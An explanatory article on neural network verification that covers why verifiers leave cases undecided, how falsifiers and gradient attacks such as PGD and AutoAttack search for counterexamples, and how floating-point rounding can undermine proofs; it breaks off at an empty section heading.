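# Searching for counterexamples where a neural network verifier reaches no verdict

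## Why verifiers leave cases undecided and what a counterexample search can settle

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. A program that attempts such a proof is called a verifier. Ordinary testing cannot prove this because it runs the network only on inputs that somebody chose or sampled, and most sets are too large to test in full. For example, the set of all versions of a photograph with any pixel up to one per cent brighter or darker contains more images than any computer could run. Since 2020, researchers have measured progress in the field through a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest round, whose test networks include ones that advise aircraft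 on avoiding collisions, predict when an aircraft part will wear out and recognise traffic signs.

A verifier can prove a property, refute it by finding an input that violates it, or stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse. Engineers can then pass the undecided case to a falsifier, a program that searches for a violating input without attempting a proof. In some cases the falsifier finds none, so the property remains undecided and whoever wants to use the network has to decide how far to trust it in those cases.

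### The problem and its three answers

A case consists of a network *f*, a region *C* of inputs and a property that the network should have throughout *C*. The region is usually a small box: all inputs whose coordinates each lie within some distance ε of those of a chosen input. Researchers fold the network and the property into one number, the margin *h(x)*, which is positive exactly when the property holds at *x*. For a classifier that should answer *y*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define the margin as the smallest lead of the score for *y* over the score for any other class:

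h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_i(x) )

The verification problem is then to establish that

for every x in C, h(x) > 0.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) show in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that any combination of linear inequalities on the output can be written in this form. Each "and" becomes a minimum, each "or" becomes a maximum, and a few extra layers at the end of the network compute the result. The property holds exactly when the minimum margin over *C* is positive. A counterexample is an *x* in *C* where the margin is zero or negative.

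A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Completeness assumes that the verifier has enough resources to run to the end, as König (2025) explains in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. For example, the developers of the verifier PyRAT say in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that, given enough time, it will always return "true" or "false" for networks of a common type. A complete verifier can therefore still return "unknown" if it has a time limit, such as two minutes.

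Soundness, too, is claimed for an algorithm, and the code that implements it may be unsound. Zhou and colleagues built networks with known counterexamples and ran well-established verifiers on them. On some of these networks, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two competitions, and NeuralSAT reported every one of the false properties as proved. The cause was a bug in a library that both tools used, which assumed that an average-pooling layer always moves its window by the window's width. The developers have since fixed it.

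A deeper problem is that verifiers bound the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of addition can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues used this to build networks that behave differently on different machines and that misled every verifier they tested. A sound verifier's proof therefore applies only to the real-number version of the network, unless someone has also accounted for the deployed network's arithmetic.

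### Where "unknown" comes from

The commonest cause is a bound that is correct but too loose, and a network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show it. Take

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1,

where ReLU(z), a standard building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function stays at 0.1 up to x = 0, climbs to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Its minimum is 0.1, so the property holds.

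Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any way to bound a network. It carries a range of values through the network one operation at a time. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, the second unit lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest value these ranges allow is 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it pairs a first unit at 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with a second unit at 0.5, which requires x = 1. No single x can do both, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two units share an input.

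Splitting the region fixes this. To the left of 0, both units are 0 and the bound is exactly 0.1. To the right of 0, the bound is still −0.4, so we split that part again at 0.5. Between 0 and 0.5, the second unit is 0 and the bound is 0.1. Between 0.5 and 1, the first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so the bound is again 0.1. The three pieces cover the region and each has a positive bound, which proves the property.

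A verifier with tighter bounds needs fewer splits. One relaxation that Bunel and colleagues describe encloses the graph of each ReLU whose input has uncertain sign in a triangle, whose upper side is the straight line between the graph's two end points. Over the whole region it gives a lower bound of −0.15, which is still too low to prove the property, but after the single split at 0 it proves the property on both halves. Each bound requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas interval arithmetic needs a few additions.

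Branch and bound repeats these steps on a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original case. The verifier takes a subproblem off the list, splits it, and for each piece computes a lower bound on the margin and evaluates the network at some point. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds on that piece and the verifier drops it. If the margin at the point is zero or negative, the point refutes the whole case and the run ends. Any other piece goes back on the list as an open subproblem, and if the list becomes empty, the property holds. A split can halve the range of one input, as above, or fix one ReLU unit as active or inactive. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs was highly effective for small networks with few inputs but often inadequate for large ones, where hidden units provide far more places to split. In a ReLU network the procedure must finish,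 because once every unit is fixed, each piece is an easy linear problem. But *n* units of uncertain sign allow up to 2ⁿ pieces, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

A verifier can run out of time, or of memory to hold the open subproblems, before it reaches a verdict. The best measurement of how often this happens comes from a run that Ladner and colleagues describe, in which α,β-CROWN tried to verify six image classifiers on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. The designers had trained all six to make verification easier, but 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (about 5 per cent) still timed out, taking up 35 days of computing. The rate ranged from 1.3 per cent for one network to 14.3 per cent for another.

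Verifiers also leave cases undecided because they don't support some of the operations a network uses. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. Only one of the five that run on CPUs could handle networks with max-pooling layers, and it decided 5 of 400 such cases on handwritten digits and none of 100 on small colour photographs. The three that run on GPUs accepted the same networks and together decided 128 of the digit cases and 64 of the photograph cases. Newer tools also have gaps. Bright, a 2026 entrant, handles only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. People sometimes change the network to suit the tool, and any proof then applies to the replacement, not the original. For one competition benchmark, the proposers replaced a tree of small database-index networks with a single larger network because verifiers had trouble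 with switching between the small ones.

Whether a case is undecided thus depends on the verifier and the time limit. Of König's 2,500 digit cases with plain ReLU networks, at least one of the five CPU-based verifiers decided 1,913, but only 42 were decided by all five.

### What the best current tools leave over

Thirteen tools competed in 2026, compared with seven ranked in 2025. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. The winner's results on the main track follow, with some of the track's 24 benchmarks shown separately.

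| Benchmark | Cases | Proved | Refuted | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Hard cases from the six-classifier run | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
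| Whole track | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Of the 209 cases, 208 are undecided, and nearly all of those involve images. The other one drew a penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer. The overall share of 6 per cent doesn't predict the share for other networks, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes cases that a simple bound could prove, and the CORA benchmark has a deliberately short time limit of about 30 seconds per case.

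The vision-transformer results also show how hard it is to audit a proof. ACT, a tool from Sydney, reported all 200 cases as proved, 77 more than the winner, and scored full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The proposers had already removed nearly every case that an attack could refute. Zhou and colleagues recall that in 2023 another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100 per cent on a vision-transformer benchmark, a result that later turned out to be unsound. That is a reason to want evidence beyond ACT's score, though it is not evidence against ACT.

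### What a search can settle

A counterexample is much easier to audit. One input in *C* with a margin of zero or less settles the case, and checking it means confirming that the input lies in the region and running the network once, however the input was found. The competition's rules rely on this check. When two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation, and the organisers run the network on its input to check the result.

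Finding a counterexample also often takes little computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs a gradient attack, which steps repeatedly towards lower margins, and then tries two bounding methods without any splitting. On the main track, it refuted 1,007 cases, 85 per cent of the number the winner refuted, and proved 544, 27 per cent of the number the winner proved.

A failed search, however, does not by itself show that no counterexample exists. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edges of their regions while classifying correctly wherever an attack was likely to look. They kept the 206 counterexamples that neither an attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps nor AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, could find. In the two networks they examined closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than a thousandth of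 a unit from correctly classified inputs, in regions that extended 0.2 or 0.5 units each way. These networks are artificial and are poor evidence of how often ordinary training leaves such hidden counterexamples, but they show that a strong attack can miss ones that exist. The result also depends heavily on the tool used. On 60 cases from a benchmark of this kind in 2026, α,β-CROWN refuted 45 and SuperSimple none.

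Szász and colleagues make the same point using the definitions of soundness and completeness. A program that returns "true" whenever its search finds no counterexample is complete, because it never fails to confirm a true property, but it is not sound. SobolBox, another entrant, works much like this. It samples the region, optimises from the most promising points, and reports that the property holds if, judging by the outputs it found, no violation is possible. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 the organisers accepted 204 of them and penalised the tool only twice. However, all but one of the 204 concerned networks with five inputs or fewer, compared with thousands for an image, and with so few inputs samples can cover the region fairly densely.

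If a sound verifier runs first and a falsifier second, every case is proved, refuted or remaining. A case remains if the verifier left it undecided and the falsifier found no counterexample. Many verifiers run a short attack before they begin verification, so one search has often already failed on an undecided case.

Undecided cases can determine which of two networks ranks as more robust, as two of the six classifiers in the 60,000-case run show. The two share a basic design and a task, but one is wider. α,β-CROWN proved the narrower network robust on 66.0 per cent of the test images and timed out on 6.6 per cent; for the wider network it proved 60.3 per cent and timed out on 14.3 per cent. The true share of images on which the network is robust therefore lies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the narrower network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one. The narrower network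 ranks higher if every undecided case counts as a failure, but the wider one does if every undecided case counts as safe. A falsifier that refuted 858 of the wider network's 1,433 undecided cases would settle the ranking in favour of the narrower network. If it refuted only a few dozen, someone would have to decide whether the other 1,400 should count for nothing because nobody has proved them robust, or for something because a serious search found no counterexample.

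## Passing undecided work from verifier to falsifier and checking what comes back

The simplest way to hand over the wider network's 1,433 undecided cases is to list the network, region and property for each. Any falsifier can start from this list, because the verifier started from the same inputs. But the list omits the verifier's partial results. After 1,000 seconds on a case, the verifier may have proved the property on nearly all of the region, and a falsifier without those results will search the proved parts again.

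The verifier can instead hand over its open subproblems. If it split the input range, each open subproblem is a smaller box and can be treated as a separate case. The competition's specification language allows a region made up of several boxes, as Ladner and colleagues note, so one file could describe them all. If the verifier split hidden units, an open subproblem is the set of inputs for which, say, unit 17 is on and unit 40 is off. That set is rarely a box, and a standard attack, which keeps its inputs inside a box, has no simple way to enforce such conditions. The falsifier can then drop the conditions and search a larger area. This is somewhat less efficient but still correct, since any input in the region with a margin of zero or less refutes the case.

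### Residual programs

Handing over only the unfinished part is an idea from ordinary software verification, where it is called conditional model checking. A first verifier writes a file, called a condition, that records which executions of a program it has proved safe, and a second tool works on the others. Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues (2018) explain in *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers* that few tools can read conditions because such tools are hard to write. Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim (2015) had already avoided this problem for testing in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* by turning the condition into an ordinary program, called the residual program, which any testing tool can run.

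They treat a program as a graph whose nodes are locations in the code. Each edge carries one assignment, branch test or assertion. The condition is an automaton (Q, δ, q₀, q_s) that follows an execution edge by edge. Q is its set of states, δ gives the moves between them, q₀ is the start, and q_s is the safe state, which the automaton never leaves. The automaton must be able to follow every execution, and no execution that has reached q_s may violate an assertion.

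Beyer and colleagues give a small example, in which *val* can be any integer and % gives a remainder:

```
if (val >= 0)  out = val%2 * val%3;
else           out = -val;
assert(out >= 0);
```

The verifier proves the assertion for val < 0 but reaches no verdict on the first branch because that branch uses non-linear arithmetic. The condition therefore moves to q_s on the edge for val < 0 and stays in ordinary states on the other edge.

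Czech and colleagues build the residual program by running the graph and the automaton in step. The new program starts at the pair (l₀, q₀), where l₀ is the first location. It has an edge from (l, q) to (l′, q′) whenever q ≠ q_s, the original program has an edge from l to l′, and the automaton moves from q to q′ along that edge. The new edge carries the same operation as the original. The construction stops at q_s. In the example, the residual program ends at once for negative values and checks the assertion only for the others.

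This construction, called a product, yields a residual program that is safe if and only if the original program is safe. A failing execution of the original never enters q_s, so the construction copies every step of it. Conversely, every edge of the residual program comes from an edge of the original, so any execution that fails in the residual program also fails in the original.

Their second method, slicing, uses the condition only to list the assertions that are still unproved, then deletes every statement that cannot influence any of them. The guarantee is weaker here because the theorem establishes that a safe slice implies a safe program, but not the reverse. A slice must preserve the original program's violations, but the definition also allows it to add new ones. An engineer who finds a failing test on a slice should therefore rerun it on the whole program.

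Czech and colleagues tried both methods on seven small C programs. They stopped the verifier CPAchecker before it finished, then used KLEE, another tool, to generate tests for what was left. The table shows how many tests KLEE produced.

| Program | Whole program | Product | Slice | Slice of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even/sign | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Array search | 14 | 17 | 14 | 8 |
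| Array sort | 19 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| get_tag | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| mim7to8 | 48 | 79 | 28 | 48 |
| esc_uri | 29 | 51 | 26 | 38 |
| Total | 131 | 179 | 93 | 121 |

Slicing cut the number of tests by 29 per cent, while the product raised it by 37 per cent. The product can grow because the verifier unrolls loops and the construction copies the unrolled code. Slicing saved almost no time overall because building a slice also takes time. Over all seven programs, partial verification plus testing took 100.8 seconds with whole programs and 100.5 seconds with slices. Testing the whole program was the fastest of the four options for four of the seven. The largest program had only 939 locations and KLEE handles much larger ones well, so the experiment is weak evidence about settings where each test takes a lot of computation.

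Beyer and colleagues later loosened the definition, so that a reducer is any procedure whose output contains at least the executions not yet proved and at most those of the original program. Returning the program unchanged meets this definition, though it saves no work. The definition likewise allows a falsifier to ignore the conditions on hidden units. A reducer lets any existing verifier or test generator take over unfinished work, and Beyer and colleagues built such combinations from four verifiers and three test generators.

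The theorem about the product also holds for networks. Closed subproblems contain no counterexample, so a case has the property exactly if every open subproblem has it. An engineer could write a network as C code, with one branch per ReLU, and run the software tools on it, but the tools work less well on networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of them and a wrong one on 3 per cent. For networks, it is more practical to hand over a list of open subproblems.

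One weakness also carries over. The handover removes the proved part from the search, so if the proof rests on a false assumption, the falsifier can't find the errors there. In the example above, the proof for negative values is correct for mathematical integers. On most processors, however, negating the lowest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, returns the same number. The assertion then fails in the branch that the residual program has dropped. Czech and colleagues ran into this problem too. CPAchecker assumed no overflow, and KLEE found the overflow errors only where the responsible code was still in the program it received.

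### A narrow dip worked through

A network with one input and three hidden units shows what a handover can gain. Let

h(x) = 1 − 1100 b(x), for x between 0 and 1,

where b(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502).

The function b is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 0.001 at x = 0.501, falls back to 0 at x = 0.502 and stays at 0 after that. The margin is therefore 1 almost everywhere, but it dips to 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 at x = 0.501. It is zero or negative wherever b(x) is at least 1/1100, which is from about x = 0.500909 to x = 0.501091. The property is false, and all the violations lie in this interval, which is about 0.00018 wide.

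Suppose the verifier encloses each ReLU whose input has uncertain sign between two straight lines. Its lower bound on the margin is then also a straight line, and the verifier evaluates the network at the end of the piece where that line is lowest. The first bisection gives [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. On [0, 0.5] all three units are 0, so the bound is 1 and the verifier proves the property there. On [0.5, 1] the lower line for the second unit is x − 0.501, which is −0.001 at the left end. The network multiplies this by 2,200, so the bound is −1.2. The true margin at that end is 1, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, and it splits the piece again at 0.75.

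On [0.75, 1] all three units are active and their terms cancel:

(x − 0.5) − 2(x − 0.501) + (x − 0.502) = 0.

The bound is 1 again and the piece closes. Every further bisection also closes the right half and leaves the left half open with a bound of −1.2. After eight bisections, the verifier has proved 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256 = 255/256 of the domain. Only the cell from 0.5 to 0.50390625 is still open.

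If time runs out here and the falsifier receives only the original case, it has to find a target that covers 0.018 per cent of the domain. The probability that 10,000 uniform samples all miss it is

(1 − 0.00018)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16.

Inside the open cell the same target covers 0.00018 × 256 ≈ 4.7 per cent, and 100 samples all miss it with probability

(1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009.

To get the miss probability that low over the whole domain would take about 26,000 samples.

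A gradient attack gains as much from starting in the open cell. The gradient is zero outside the dip, so an attack that starts there never moves. An attack that starts on the slopes of the dip reaches a violation if its steps are small enough. Only 0.2 per cent of random starting points drawn from the whole domain lie on these slopes, compared with 51 per cent of those drawn from the open cell.

The open cell is small enough to search completely. It contains 65,537 of the numbers that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, while the whole domain contains more than a billion. A falsifier could try all 65,537 and either find a counterexample or show that a deployed program using this arithmetic has none in the cell. Exhaustive search becomes impractical with more inputs, because five inputs with that many values each have about 10²⁴ combinations.

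The example makes the handover look more useful than it usually is. The gain equals the factor by which the proof shrinks the search area, here 256, and verifiers rarely shrink the input region of an image classifier that much, because splitting inputs works badly on large networks. The example also uses a crude verifier. With the triangle relaxation from the previous section, the lowest point of the relaxed problem is x = 0.501 from the start, so a verifier that tries that point refutes the case without splitting anything. A later section covers searches that use such points.

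### Attacking before, during and after the proof

Many verifiers search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, including all three that Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) studied in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. NNV, a competition entrant from Vanderbilt University, evaluates the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs and starts a proof only if none violates the property.

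The main reason to run the attack before the verifier is to save time. If the property is false, the verifier cannot prove it and finishes only if it happens to evaluate the network at a counterexample. Attacking a true property wastes time, but nobody knows in advance whether the property is true. It therefore makes sense to start with the attack, which is faster and within a few seconds refutes a large share of the cases that any method can refute.

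An attack can also run alongside the proof. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, runs an attack and a simple branch and bound in parallel, for most networks on the same GPU. If one method gets stuck, the other may still reach an answer, but the two compete for the same hardware. VeriNet, one of the verifiers in the study by Kaulen, König and Hoos, combines the two more closely. Whenever its relaxed problem yields a possible violation, it starts a short gradient search from that point.

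A falsifier that runs after the verifier gets the open subproblems, and it can spend far longer on each case because fewer are left. The remaining cases are harder, however. The first attack has already removed those with easy counterexamples, so repeating it with the same settings will refute a smaller share than before. Restricting the search to the open subproblems can change this. In the dip example, a hundred samples before the proof would have found the violation with a probability of about 2 per cent, while a hundred afterwards, in the open cell, find it with a probability of 99 per cent. If the verifier can't hand over its open subproblems, the later attack should at least differ from the earlier one in its method or starting points.

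Time for a longer attack can come from stopping verifier runs that are likely to time out. Kaulen, König and Hoos trained a classifier to predict, during branch and bound, whether the verifier will reach a verdict before its 600-second limit. Some of the classifier's inputs are fixed at the start, such as the number of hidden units of uncertain sign, the first lower bound, and the smallest margin that the initial attack reached. Others change during the run, including the number of branches, the fraction of them already proved, the depth of the tree and the current bounds. Every 10 seconds, a separately trained random forest (a vote among 200 decision trees) estimated the probability of a timeout, and the method stopped the run if that probability was above 99 per cent.

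Early stopping reduced the running time to 36 per cent of the original on average over 11 benchmarks. Among runs that lasted beyond the first check, it stopped 84 per cent of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of those that the verifier would have decided. It saved the most time where timeouts dominated. On 500 vision-transformer cases, α,β-CROWN decided 251 in 41.9 GPU-hours without early stopping and the same 251 in 1.9 GPU-hours with it. The 40 hours saved would give a falsifier more than nine minutes of GPU time for each of the 249 undecided cases, which is ample.

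These figures come from replaying recorded runs. Training the method also requires such recordings, so the verifier must first run to its full limit on a few hundred similar cases. The method did worse where it had few examples to learn from. On a small convolutional network with a single timeout among 980 cases, it stopped 10 cases that α,β-CROWN would have decided.

Stopping the verifier when it was about to succeed matters more in a pipeline than in a benchmark. If the property is true, the falsifier will find nothing, and the case will stay undecided although a few more minutes of verification would have proved it. Stopping early also leaves the falsifier more of the region to search. A sensible compromise is to save the verifier's state when it stops, use the freed time to run the falsifier on the open subproblems, and resume the proof on those where it finds no counterexample.

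### Replaying a counterexample

A falsifier often works on something other than the deployed system, such as a slice, a simplified network or a copy converted to another software library, so any input it returns is only a candidate counterexample. To confirm it, an engineer checks that the input lies in the region, runs the deployed software on it and checks whether the output violates the property. This catches simple mistakes as well as subtle ones. Agate came last in 2026 partly because a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples made them invalid, which the organisers discovered when they replayed them.

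Rounding causes a subtler problem. In the dip example, 32-bit numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so storing an input can shift it by up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. With a slope of 1,100, that shift can change the margin by up to 0.00003. A candidate with a margin of −0.1 remains a counterexample after such a change, but one with a margin of −0.00001 may not. Rounding inside the network can change the margin further.

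Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers of the 2025 competition encountered, for the first time, counterexamples that violated the property on the hardware where a tool had found them but not on the hardware used for checking. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting violations to within 10⁻⁶. Leaving aside SobolBox, which doesn't claim to be sound, the number of incorrect results on the main track rose from 7 to 58 with the tolerance, and two tools swapped places in the ranking. This is probably because a looser check accepts more counterexamples, and each of these can cause another tool's proof to be scored as incorrect.

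Tolerance on the input is worse than tolerance on the output because it enlarges the region being checked. Suppose the region in the example ended at x = 0.5009. The smallest margin in that region would be 0.01, so the property would hold and a verifier could prove it. But a checker that accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the region would accept x = 0.501, where the margin is −0.1, as a counterexample, so the proof and the counterexample would both count as correct.

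Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rule for 2026, so the input must now lie in the region exactly. The organisers run the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of one software package. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that reported a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference run is also rounded and another machine might classify a borderline candidate differently.

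A competition needs a neutral reference for checking counterexamples, but the owner of a single system can check them on the deployed software. If an input violates the property there, the system has a defect, even if the network would satisfy the property in exact arithmetic. A candidate that violates the property only in the falsifier's copy of the network is less urgent, but it is worth rerunning after every change of hardware or library, because its margin is nearly zero and a small change in rounding could make it negative.

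### Failures in the part already proved

Replay catches false counterexamples but not false proofs, and a pipeline that attacks only undecided cases never tests those reported as proved. Rounding can break even a very simple property. It is easy to prove for real numbers that SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

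Szász and colleagues built networks that misled every verifier they tested, and these networks show how large the effect can be. Each is a digit classifier with an added detector unit that makes it give wrong answers in certain environments. One detector reacts to arithmetic precision. Depending on how they built the network, its accuracy was 98.11 per cent in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic, or the reverse.

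Another detector reacts to the order of additions, which can depend on how many images the computer processes at once. On one GPU setup, the same network classified 0.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues also prove when interval bounds are reliable. The bounds contain the deployed program's output if the program always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier follows that order at the same precision, rounding its bounds outwards. If the order can vary, then for some inputs the bounds don't contain the output. To find failures of this kind, the falsifier has to run the deployed implementation.

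An attacker built these networks, and the evidence on ordinary ones is more reassuring. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a certifier that first bounds how fast the margin can change with the input. It certifies an image if the margin is larger than this bound times the radius ε. The certifier is itself formally verified and computes with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could make its certificates false. Murray found false certificates on three image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a gradient attack found no counterexample for any certified test image.

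Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add one million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the next layer. In real-number arithmetic, this leaves the classifier almost unchanged. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and the attack now refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for digits. Similar changes to the other two networks led to 204 refuted certificates (2.5 per cent) for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9 per cent) for small colour photographs. The true numbers may be higher, since the attack can miss counterexamples.

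As a remedy, Murray adds to the certifier's test a term that bounds how far rounding can move the output anywhere within the radius. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the attack refuted, takes milliseconds per image, and loses little verified accuracy except on the colour photographs. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks. For other networks, an engineer can also run the falsifier on a sample of the proved cases, using the deployed software, precision and batch size. This is most worthwhile when someone else supplied the weights.

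## Attacks that follow the gradient through the input region

Most falsifiers for neural networks are gradient attacks. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each input coordinate would change the margin. The attack moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until it finds a counterexample or reaches its step limit.

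### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. Each step computes

x_{k+1} = P( x_k − α · sign(∇h(x_k)) ).

Here ∇h is the gradient of the margin, "sign" replaces every slope by +1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. P is the projection, which returns a point that has left the region to the nearest point inside it. If coordinate *i* must lie between l_i and u_i, the projection just cuts it off at those limits:

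P(x)_i = min( max(x_i, l_i), u_i ).

The formula uses only the signs of the gradient because a box lets each coordinate move independently between its limits, so it is best to move every coordinate by the full step size, even where the gradient is small. FGSM, an older attack, takes a single step of this kind, with a step size equal to the region's radius ε.

A gradient attack can fail on a small classifier with one input *x* between −1 and 1. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 0.2 + 0.1*x* and class B by 0.5 − 0.6*x*. The margin is the smaller of the two leads. The property is false because the lead over B is −0.1 at *x* = 1.

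PGD starts at x = 0 with a step size of 0.25. The smaller lead there is over A, and it shrinks to the left, so the attack moves to −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and then −1. The margin at −1 is 0.1. The next step would go to −1.25, but the projection puts it back at −1. The attack is stuck at a local minimum, a point where the margin is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest in the region.

One remedy is to restart the attack from random points. Any run that starts to the right of x = 0.43, where the two leads are equal, moves right and finds the counterexample. These points make up 29 per cent of the region, so ten random starts all miss with a probability of about 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. Attacking one target class at a time works here without random restarts. PGD on the lead over B alone moves from x = 0 to x = 1 in four steps. This method needs a separate run for every rival class, so attacks on networks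 with many classes usually target only the rivals with the highest scores.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of a quarter of the radius and three random starts, which are typical current settings. Most runs gain little from more steps. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses (the loss is the quantity the attack is meant to raise, much like a negative margin). They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

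### Better objectives, step sizes and starting points

Many versions of PGD follow the cross-entropy loss, which training normally uses, instead of the margin. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that this can fail for a purely numerical reason. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇f_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇f_i,

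where p_i is the probability that the network assigns to class *i*. If the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1, the other probabilities are almost 0, and so is the gradient. When the correct class leads by 110 points, a rival's probability is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then stays where it is. One photograph classifier was right on 81.3 per cent of unmodified images and still on 79.7 per cent after an attack on the cross-entropy loss. An attack that worked on the scores themselves left 41.2 per cent.

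The margin does not have this problem, because its gradient is ∇f_y − ∇f_i. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses the margin between probabilities instead of scores and reports better results than earlier single attacks. No objective is best for every network, so it is worth trying more than one.

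Croce and Hein also remove the need to choose a step size. Their version, APGD, begins with steps as wide as the whole region. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving at the current step size. It then resumes from the best point so far. With the margin as the objective, APGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 37 of 43 networks, but on average it lowered accuracy under attack only from 50.4 to 49.5 per cent.

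Two random starting points in a small region often give nearly the same output, so attacks from them may end in the same way. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starting points whose outputs differ more. They draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the network's outputs, take two gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the outputs, and start PGD from there. On a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, this increased the average distance between the outputs of starting points from 0.38 to 6.41. For the same amount of computation, accuracy under attack fell from 46.1 to 44.5 per cent. A tuned version reached 44.00 per cent with 3,000 gradient steps per image, while the best earlier attack needed 180,000 to reach 44.03 per cent. On handwritten digits, the diversified starts made almost no difference.

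AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as refuted if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss
- APGD on the DLR loss, aimed at nine target classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which makes random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients

Combining the four attacks is useful because they fail on different networks. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, FAB found no counterexamples and left the accuracy at 79.3 per cent. APGD on the DLR loss reduced it to 32.3 per cent, Square Attack to 20.4 per cent, and all four together to 18.5 per cent.

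### Turning a safety property into a classifier

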